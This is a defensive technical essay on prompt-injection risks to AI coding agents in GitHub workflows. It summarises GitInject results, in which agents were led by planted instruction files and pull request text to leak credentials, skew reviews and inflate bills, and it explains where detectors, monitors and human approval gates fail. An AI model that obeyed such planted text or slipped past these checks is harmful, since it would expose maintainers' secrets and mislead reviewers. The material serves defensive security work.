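An agent can review a pull request without treating the outsider's files as guidance if the workflow checks out the default branch and supplies the proposed change as text. The agent then loads the owners' CLAUDE.md, and if the change includes its own CLAUDE.md, the agent sees it as one more edited file. However, the agent can't run the changed code, because that code isn't in its working copy.

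Isbarov and colleagues tested a simpler measure, deleting every Markdown file (the `.md` format that CLAUDE.md uses) from the checkout before the agent started. This also removes ordinary documentation, which the agent may need to review, and leaves in place instructions in other formats, such as the custom commands that Google's agent loads from TOML files. Checking out the default branch requires no list of dangerous file names, because all the agent's configuration then comes from a branch that only trusted people can change.

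A rule that skips the agent when a pull request changes only instruction files gives no protection, because the outsider can also change a code file in the same pull request. None of these measures helps once someone has merged a harmful instruction file, since the trusted branch then contains it.

### How much each measure helped in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these limits against the nine GitInject attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four of the attacks steal credentials, four manipulate a review and one increases the owner's bill. To measure how much useful work each limit prevented, the researchers also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, missing tests or outdated documentation.

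| Measure | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Useful tasks completed, of 5 | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Checkout doesn't save the workflow token | 6 | 5 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of Google's model key, the bill |
| Fewer tools | 5 | 4 | Four manipulated reviews, the bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 | Two attacks in pull request text, the bill |
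| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 | One manipulated review, the bill |
| Only trusted authors' pull requests accepted | 0 | 4 | Nothing in this set |
| Those three measures plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | Nothing in this set |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything |

One line in the workflow file prevents the token from being saved, and adding it blocked no useful work. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout component, with or without an AI agent. Restricting tools stopped all four credential thefts but also blocked one task that needed a shell. It could not stop the manipulated reviews, because they need no tool.

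The researchers recommend the first three measures together as a baseline for automatic review of outsiders' changes. With all three, the agent completed as many tasks as it did with tool restrictions alone, but two attacks still worked. One put a fake audit notice in the pull request's description, which file filters don't remove. The other increased the bill, and the workflow has no precise fix for that because the outsider needs only a long description. Owners could reduce the cost by writing their own check of the description's length, to run before the workflow calls the model.

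The author filter let none of the nine attacks through because the researchers chose only attacks from people outside the trusted list, and the filter refuses everyone outside that list. The set contains no attacks through issues and no harmful files merged before the filter was in place. The useful-work score is also of little use to a project that wants automatic reviews for strangers, because the filter refuses them all.

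Forbidding the agent to merge stopped none of the nine attacks, because none needed a merge to publish a credential, hide a flaw or cost the owner money. It does stop the agent from merging harmful code itself, but this test did not measure that benefit.

Nine attacks and five tasks are too few to estimate how often each measure would work elsewhere. The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who learned that a project removes Markdown files could try another kind of instruction file, so the scores for the narrower measures are probably too high.

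### How GitHub Agentic Workflows combines the limits

Agentic Workflows is the fullest published design of this kind. Owners describe a task in prose and list the changes the agent may propose. A program called a compiler turns this into an ordinary GitHub workflow with several jobs. Suppose a project opens its triage agent to everyone, lets the agent read strangers' text, and permits one comment and one label per run. When a stranger opens an issue, the workflow goes through these steps:

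1. It checks whether this person may start the agent, then cleans up the issue's text.
2. The agent runs in a container with a read-only token and access only to listed sites.
3. The agent proposes a comment and a label. A separate server checks their format and records them in a file, but has no access to GitHub's interface for making changes.
4. After the agent finishes, the workflow blanks out known secrets and stores the file.
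5. A second AI agent, which has no write permission, examines the proposals for threats.
6. A job with write permission checks the proposals against the owners' limits and carries them out.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an early clean-up that stops the text from notifying people by name, removes links to untrusted sites and turns HTML tags into harmless characters. In GitHub's example, the words inside a hidden comment survive this conversion, so the model can still read them. The clean-up also cuts off text above half a megabyte, but the longest description GitHub accepts is far shorter, so the cap would not have stopped GitInject's attack on the owner's bill.

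A container separate from the agent's, called an API proxy, holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the model's provider. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't read the key and use it elsewhere. But GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to distinguish legitimate requests from those of other code in the agent's container, so that code may be able to use the model at the owner's expense while the job runs.

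A fully isolated container would lack the compilers and other programs that a coding agent needs, so GitHub gives the agent mostly read-only access to the runner's own files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can then use the installed programs, but secrets are hidden from it only if GitHub has covered every folder that contains one.

### What the write job checks

In the October 2026 working draft of GitHub's specification, the write job processes staged writes in a fixed order. It checks the format, checks the number of changes, cleans the text, filters links, checks which repository each change would affect, and resolves references to items that don't exist yet. A staged write that fails a check must not reach GitHub.

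If the agent proposes more changes than the cap allows, the job rejects all of them. For example, if the owners allow three new issues and the agent proposes five, the job rejects all five. An outsider could exploit this to make a run produce nothing, but can't use that run to flood the project. The cap applies to each run separately, so a stranger who opens 50 issues could still trigger 50 comments.

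Owners can also give each kind of change its own credential, so the part of the job that posts comments can't start other workflows, even if it has a flaw. For pull requests, the specification allows protected files, which the agent can't change in the normal way. This is useful for dependency lists and other files that affect later runs.

Some protections depend on settings that owners might assume are on. The list of permitted link destinations is empty by default, which turns the link filter off, so a comment could include a link to a malicious site. The draft also contradicts itself about changes to other repositories when owners have listed no permitted ones, since one passage requires the job to reject the changes and another treats an empty list as no restriction. Owners who want the stricter behaviour should list the permitted repositories and test the result.

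### The risks that GitHub says remain

The specification names eight threats and states, for each, what the design does not prevent.

| Threat | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Planted text controls the agent | The agent proposes something that looks legitimate and stays within its limits, but is wrong for the project |
| Someone tampers with the workflow's settings | An attacker who controls the source repository can rewrite any workflow |
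| The agent leaks a credential | Scanners miss new formats, disguised credentials and tokens created during the run |
| The agent uses too many resources | It can still use a lot within its limits |
| The agent changes another repository | A badly written list of permitted repositories allows the wrong target |
| An untrusted run alters notes that a trusted run later reads | A compromised runner may tamper with the stored notes directly |
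| The agent plants a fake copy of a repository on the runner | The write job may push content from the wrong folder to a permitted repository |
| Private data reaches a public page | Owners can turn the protection off unless they use strict mode |

Most of these risks depend on a mistake by the owners or a break-in somewhere else, but the first can occur even when every part of the design works as intended, because a program can count comments and check links but can't tell whether a comment gives bad advice. An outsider who controls the triage agent in the example could still make it post one misleading comment and attach one wrong label. Under the grades used earlier, that is a low risk. If the owners had also allowed pull requests, the same weakness would be a medium risk, or a high one for files that change later runs.

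The specification describes what the software must do, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether it does. GitInject tested five targets, but Agentic Workflows was not one of them. An independent test of the complete design, with attackers who adapt to it, would be stronger evidence than the number of layers.

### How a private file can pass every check

Suppose the triage agent can read the organisation's private repositories and may post one comment. A stranger's issue leads it to copy a private design document into that comment. The write job posts the comment because it has the right format, stays within the cap, contains no credential or link, and goes to the permitted repository.

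GitLost worked much like this. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an agent can read other repositories only if the owners supply a personal access token that covers them. Once they do, the agent's read filter allows every repository the token can open, unless the owners narrow the filter. Owners might create a broad token for one task, such as finding related bugs in a neighbouring project, and expose all their private code.

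The October specification describes a guard that stops private workflows from sending data to public places. In GitLost, the workflow belonged to a public repository, so this guard might not have helped. A token that can access only the repositories the task needs is a more dependable limit.

### Warnings in the prompt and AI detectors

Developers can also prompt a model to resist or detect planted instructions. The simplest way is to tell it that issue text is untrusted. This takes almost no effort and may stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed.

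According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the second AI agent in Agentic Workflows runs by default whenever the owners permit any changes. It receives the original task, the proposed text and any code changes, and reports any planted instructions, leaked secrets or malicious code it detects. If it finds a threat or fails to finish, the workflow makes no changes. Owners can add ordinary scanners, use a different model or turn the AI check off.

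Such a detector can catch attacks that fixed rules miss. A rule that limits pull requests to one per run would allow the invisible image tag that Microsoft's team found, while a model might detect that the tag sends readers' login sessions to a stranger. A detector that catches even half of these cases is useful, as long as it can only block changes, not override the other limits.

The detector is much weaker as the only barrier. By default, it uses the same model as the agent it checks, and it reads material that the same outsider has influenced. Text that leads the agent to treat a change as routine may have the same effect on the detector. Using a different model gives only limited protection, since many of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition also worked on other models.

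A warning in the prompt didn't stop Google's component from disclosing credentials, and most of the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed once attackers adapted to them. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that models can't yet reliably detect a malicious instruction in a file that their software directs them to follow, which leaves workflow limits as the main protection.

Detectors also raise false alarms. GitHub's documentation lists these among the common problems and suggests refining the detector's instructions or temporarily disabling it to find the cause. A maintainer who has to fix blocked runs every week may leave the detector off, so the workflow should be acceptably safe without it.

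Developers can also scan an agent's code for unsafe prompts before running it. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a query for its code scanner, CodeQL, that checks JavaScript and TypeScript programs for system prompt injection, a flaw that lets outside text end up among a model's main instructions. The query can help a project that builds its own agent in those languages, but it doesn't determine whether a model will follow instructions in a particular issue. A project that only uses a vendor's component has little code of its own to scan.

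Before relying on a warning or a detector, maintainers can consider what the agent could do if it failed. If a triage agent could only post one misleading comment, a warning or detector is a reasonable way to make that rarer. If the agent could publish a release or read every private repository, the project needs a narrower token or a separate write job, because one successful attack would be enough to cause serious harm.

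## Which actions should wait for a person, and when does approval help?

A program can check the length, format and destination of a proposed change, but it can't tell whether the project's owners want it. For actions where that judgement matters, owners can add an approval gate, which stops the automation until an authorised person lets it continue. How much a gate helps depends on where it stops the automation, what the person sees, and how many other requests they have already answered.

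### Four places for a gate

Requiring approval before an agent starts can prevent more harm than requiring it later, but the maintainer has less to judge because they can read only what the stranger wrote. Later, the maintainer can read what the agent produced, but by then the agent has already run.

| Gate | What the approver sees | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | The stranger's issue or proposed change | Nothing |
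| Before one action | The command, comment or change that the agent proposes | The agent has spent money and used any tool that needs no approval |
| Before a merge | The changed code, test results and reviews | Tests have run the code, and the agent's comments and commits are public |
| Before a release or deployment | The waiting job and, if the workflow shows it, the version to publish | The code is on the main branch, where other jobs and developers have run it |

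### Before the agent starts

GitHub has a built-in gate of this kind for pull requests from forks. Owners can require approval for people who are new to GitHub and have never had a change merged into the project, for anyone who has never had a change merged there (the default), or for everyone outside the project and its organisation. GitHub warns that under the first two options, an attacker who gets a harmless change merged, such as a corrected typo, no longer needs approval for later pull requests.

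GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells the maintainer to inspect the changed files, especially any in the workflow folder. If the project runs an agent, the maintainer should also check for changes to agent instruction files, which the guidance doesn't mention.

This approval gate applies to the `pull_request` trigger, where GitHub already withholds secrets from forks. It doesn't cover the triggers where an attacker could steal the most from an agent. Workflows that use `pull_request_target` run regardless of the approval setting, and GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research group, points out that a comment on a pull request also starts `issue_comment` workflows without this approval.

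Experienced teams can overlook this gap. The infrastructure company Cloud Posse had long required maintainers to approve workflows that pull requests trigger, but its *Security Update* notes how easy it is to assume that this rule also covers `pull_request_target`. The company removed a workflow that used that trigger from its documentation repository after a researcher, Aviv Donenfeld, reported it. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the workflow.

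Owners can require approval for a job, whichever event started the workflow, by having the job refer to an environment with required reviewers. An environment is a named set of secrets and rules, and the job can't start until it satisfies the rules, which here means that one of the reviewers has approved it. GitHub's *Triggers* describes an Agentic Workflows setting, `manual-approval`, that applies an environment's rules to the workflow's first job.

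### Before one action

Coding agents on a developer's computer often ask permission for each command. That rarely works on a runner because nobody is watching, but a staged write can serve the same purpose. The agent finishes its work, and the job that would make the change waits while a person reads the proposed comment or code.

GitHub Agentic Workflows also has a staged mode, which summarizes the changes an agent would make without making them. Owners can use it to try out a new workflow. It is less suitable as a routine approval step, because a later run may propose different changes from the ones the owner read.

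Requiring approval for one action doesn't restrict the others. If an agent must wait before commenting but can fetch any web page, it can send a secret to an outside server before anyone sees the proposed comment.

### Before a merge or a release

A reviewer can read the finished change before it is merged. If a project requires approvals, someone other than the requester has to approve a Copilot pull request, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes an earlier decision, in which the agent leaves its changes on a separate branch and a person chooses whether to create a pull request. In a public repository, this decision comes too late to stop a leak, because the branch is already visible.

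Environments are most useful before a release or deployment. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the waiting job can use the environment's secrets only after approval. An owner can store the publishing token there, so that neither the agent nor any earlier job has it. This protection fails if a copy of the token exists elsewhere, as it did at Cline.

Owners can also misconfigure the approval settings. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, they can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one has to approve, so adding reviewers speeds up approval without making it stricter. Owners can prevent people from approving deployments they started. Administrators can bypass approval unless owners disable this.

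GitHub's instructions for approving a deployment are to open the run, select an environment and click a button. Unlike the instructions for fork runs, they don't include reading the code. Maintainers who want an informed decision should have the workflow display the exact commit and the changes since the last release.

### Deciding when to ask

Every request takes someone's time, so a project needs a way to decide which requests are worthwhile. A simple rule is to ask when

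p × d × H > c

Here p is the chance that the action is hostile, d is the chance that the reviewer stops a hostile action, H is the loss avoided by stopping it, and c is the loss caused by asking. The left side is the average loss that one approval request prevents. The value of c should include the reviewer's time, the delay, and the occasional rejection of a good change.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, a reviewer would stop half of the malicious ones, and each one that got through would cost the project and its users $400,000. Requiring approval would then prevent an average loss of 1/10,000 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $20 per release, so the project should require it if a review costs $5.

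For a wrong label that costs $20 to fix, the same p and d give 1/10,000 × 0.5 × $20 = $0.001, which is less than any human review costs. Even if checking a label cost only ten cents, one label in 100 would have to be hostile for the check to pay for itself.

The rule compares asking for approval with not asking, and an action can be unacceptable with or without approval. In the release example, the average loss from attacks is $40 per release without a gate and $20 with a reviewer who stops half of them. If a project can't accept a $20 loss, it should remove the agent's power to release or reduce H with technical limits.

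### Do people stop bad actions?

The value of d matters a great deal, and the best available measurement of it is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

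Testers also became less careful as a session went on, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The table applies these rates to the release example, where asking for approval costs $5.

| Chance that the reviewer stops a hostile release | Average loss prevented per request |
|---|---|
| 50% (the illustrative figure) | $20.00 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | $6.80 |
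| 13.6% (all testers) | $5.44 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $2.00 |

Below 12.5 percent, the review costs more than it saves. A person who approves one release a week will probably do better than a tester clicking through commands in the middle of another task. The testers also had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic ran the study to support a product decision, and nobody has published a similar experiment on release approvals.

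Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve almost everything if only one request in 10,000 were hostile. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

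Users' settings give clearer evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to approval requests because they get so many. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. For 43 percent of users, the rule covered a program such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

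*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found a similar pattern in 290 reports. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give them enough information. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

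*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Relying on tests this way is risky on a public project when an outsider's text has influenced the agent, because the agent may have written both the code and the tests. It is unclear whether developers who read an agent's code carefully pay the same attention to the actions it asks to take. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that researchers have mostly studied code review and action approval separately.

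### Automated approval

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking for approval of each action by default on its individual and team plans. A second model now checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the experiment, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed.

So if a project already has an automated check, d in the rule should be the reviewer's chance of stopping what the check missed, which was about 5 percent in this experiment. A person who looks for the same signs as the classifier adds little, but a maintainer who knows that nobody asked for telemetry on the documentation site can add much more.

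Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a safety company, the check still missed 7 percent of deliberately difficult attacks after Anthropic improved it.

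Those results support using an automated check for the many small actions inside a run. They don't justify using it in place of a person's approval before a release, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The check returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row. An agent on a runner has no user present, so its workflow should stop at that point.

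### Why p and d change

The past rate of attacks is a poor guide to p, the chance that a request is hostile, because attackers can read workflow files and choose their targets accordingly. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. A maintainer who used that figure for p would hardly ever ask for approval, but p can rise overnight if someone publishes a working method or attackers start scanning for a particular setup. If one request in ten were hostile, asking about a release would be worth $20,000, and even asking about a label would be worth $1.

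Gates also change p. If a project guards its releases but lets an agent edit the dependency list freely, an attacker will try the dependency list. A year without attacks is therefore a poor reason to remove a gate from an action that can do great harm. Owners should assume that someone will eventually try to exploit such an action.

Attackers can also lower d by making the hostile request look ordinary. The issue in Microsoft's telemetry case gave the reviewer an explanation that matched the code. An attacker could also tire the reviewer by opening dozens of harmless issues that each lead to an approval request before opening the hostile one.

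Unnecessary approval requests do the same damage without an attacker. Suppose a maintainer approves 50 labels before reviewing a release, and the chance of stopping a hostile release falls from 17 to 5 percent, as it did for Anthropic's testers. The release review now prevents $2 of average loss instead of $6.80. The 50 label checks prevent only five cents, at the earlier estimate of $0.001 each, so requiring them makes the project less safe.

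### Fewer requests, with more to see in them

One way to keep d high is to replace many small requests with a few important ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code run commands in a sandbox without asking reduced its permission requests by 84 percent. Protection then depends on the sandbox's limits instead of the requests, so a badly configured sandbox removes that protection.

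Some agents ask the user to approve a plan and then carry out its steps without asking again. People scrutinize plans more closely than individual requests, but this approach works poorly for an agent that reads strangers' text, because planted instructions can reach the agent after the plan is approved. The later steps still need technical limits that keep them within the approved plan.

Approval requests can also show what an action does, as well as its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs a command in a sandboxed copy of the workspace and reports the effects to an independent approver. If the approver refuses, Caper undoes the changes. On a benchmark that hid harmful behaviour inside the tools a command calls, harm occurred in 7.8 percent of cases with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent for the six existing systems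 tested. Caper blocked 1 percent of the harmless versions of the same tasks.

Wu and colleagues designed Caper for automated approvers, so the result doesn't show how much it would help human approvers. It does suggest that some bad approvals come from missing information as well as inattention. The trial run also needs a closed network, because restoring files can't undo a leak if a command has already sent out a secret.

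A useful approval request from a repository agent would show the raw text of a proposed comment, including anything the formatted page hides. For a code change, it would separate the files that affect later runs from the rest. It should also name the outsider whose text started the run, so the reviewer doesn't mistake the bot's proposal for the project's own idea.

### Approve an exact commit, not a branch

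An approval protects a project only if the automation uses the version the reviewer read. Suppose an outsider opens a harmless pull request, and a maintainer reads it and approves the waiting job. The job then fetches the outsider's branch by name. If the outsider has pushed a new commit in the meantime, the job runs code that nobody has reviewed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

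The fix is to fetch the commit the maintainer saw by its identifier, not by the branch name, which always leads to the newest commit. Git calculates each identifier from the commit's contents, so changed code gets a different one. GitHub recommends this in its code scanner documentation, both for environments and for approvals given through a label. It applies even when the workflow has a required reviewer, because the branch can still change after approval.

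Approvals given by comment are harder to secure. When a maintainer comments a command such as "deploy" on a pull request, the workflow has to look up the newest commit, which the outsider may have pushed after the maintainer's review. Checking that the maintainer has write access doesn't help, because the maintainer's comment is genuine. Comparing the times of the commit and the comment doesn't help either, since GitHub Security Lab notes that an attacker can forge a commit's date. It suggests approving with a label instead, because the event GitHub sends when someone adds a label includes the latest commit's identifier.

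Software can also catch commits pushed after approval. GitHub Security Lab describes a deployment component that stops with a warning if anyone pushes a commit between the deploy command and the deployment. The maintainer then has to look again, which takes a little time but keeps the new commit from being deployed unreviewed.

Likewise, if a person approves a comment, the write job should post the stored text that the person read, without asking the agent to write it again. Agentic Workflows can lock an issue while an agent works on it, to prevent changes partway through. The first job applies the lock, but `manual-approval` holds back that job, so the issue stays unlocked while the job waits for approval. GitHub doesn't apply the lock to pull requests.

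A commit identifier covers only what is in the repository. If the build downloads a package or a script while it runs, someone outside the project may be able to change the result after approval. For a release, it is safer to build the package first, record a hash of the finished file, and publish that same file once a person has approved it.

### Bottleneck or boundary?

GitHub's specification for Agentic Workflows rejects manual approval gates as a general solution because they create bottlenecks, "defeating automation's purpose". It proposes limiting what the agent can change instead. If an outsider has to wait two days for someone to approve an automatic request for a version number, the project gains little over having a person write the request.

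Isbarov and colleagues call approval before a run an effective boundary, but say it does not constrain the agent once a maintainer has approved the run. They therefore treat approval as a different way of running the service and did not score it in their comparison of defences.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. GitHub objects to the delay that asking for approval causes, while Isbarov and colleagues describe what a person's approval can and cannot do. GitHub also uses approval gates itself, including the one that holds back workflows on Copilot's changes. Both positions are reasons not to require approval for every run of an agent that serves strangers, because approval always adds delay and the approver can't see what the agent will do. There is still a good case for gates before merges and releases, which happen less often and give the reviewer finished work to judge.

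### Three groups of actions

The rule and the earlier risk grades divide actions into three groups. A person approves every action in the last group, however well the agent has behaved before.

| Group | Actions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Reading public files; adding a label that only sorts issues, from a fixed list | The harm is too small to justify a request |
| Automatic within limits | Posting one comment; running commands in a closed container; proposing changes to ordinary files | The limits keep the possible harm small |
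| Always approved | Merging; publishing or deploying; moving a release tag; changing workflows, dependency lists or agent instruction files; adding a label that starts a deployment; running unreviewed code with the project's credentials | One hostile action can do serious harm before anyone undoes it |

An action belongs in the middle group only while its limits are in place. Suppose reading a comment before the agent posts it costs 25 cents of a maintainer's time. If the comment could reveal a key whose theft would cost $10,000, the check is worth 50 cents with the illustrative p and d, so the project should require approval. If the agent can't reach the key or any private files, and the worst result is a misleading reply that costs $100, the check is worth only half a cent and the project can skip it.

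### An issue-triage agent

Suppose a stranger reports a crash, and the agent chooses the label "bug" from a fixed list and asks which version the person uses. The agent can add the label without approval. It can also post the comment without approval, provided that it has no access to secrets or private files and can post only once, on that issue. Approval is unnecessary here because the person reporting the crash needs an answer and the worst likely result is a bad label and a bad comment.

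The same agent shouldn't close the issue as a duplicate by itself. It can add a "possible duplicate" label and leave the decision to a maintainer, who can review labelled issues in batches. If the report mentions a security flaw, the reply should wait for a person. An outsider may be able to keep the agent from recognising such a report, so this check should supplement the limits on the comment, not replace them.

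### A review agent

Suppose an outsider proposes a change to the login code. The agent loads its instructions from the default branch, reads the change as text and posts its findings as a comment. Within limits, it can post that comment without a person's approval. A person should decide whether to merge the change, and the agent's approval shouldn't count towards the merge.

A manipulated review can still mislead the person approving a change, who may look less closely at the code after reading the review. For projects that accept outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend that a person review changes an AI has approved. The reviewer should read the sensitive parts of the change first, then use the agent's findings to look for anything they missed.

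Approval before the run is optional here. A volunteer maintainer who pays for the model may want to require it for first-time contributors, to keep strangers from running up the bill. Before approving, the maintainer can check for an oversized description and unexpected instruction files. Approving the run doesn't establish that the code is good, so the change still needs a full review before the merge.

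### A bug-fixing agent

An agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers can edit files and run tests without approval if it works in a container with no credentials, network access or shared cache. It can also open a draft pull request automatically, as long as the job with write access rejects changes to workflows, dependency lists and agent instruction files. If the fix needs a new dependency, the agent can explain why in the pull request and leave that edit to a maintainer.

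If the project's tests have access to secrets, a person should read the code before the tests run on it. GitHub requires this review by default for Copilot's pull requests. If the tests have no secrets and run on a disposable machine, they can start automatically, and the reviewer can focus on the merge.

The merge always needs approval from someone who has read the final commit, and a new commit should cancel that approval. The reviewer should compare the change with both the bug and the agent's explanation. For example, a fix for a crash in the date picker does not need to change how the program sends data.

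The release waits for approval in an environment that holds the only publishing credential. By then it may contain 20 merged fixes, and nobody is likely to reread them all. The release reviewer only has to confirm that every change since the last version went through an approved pull request and that the package comes from the commit shown on the screen. A workflow can list these changes automatically, leaving the reviewer to investigate any that nobody recognises.
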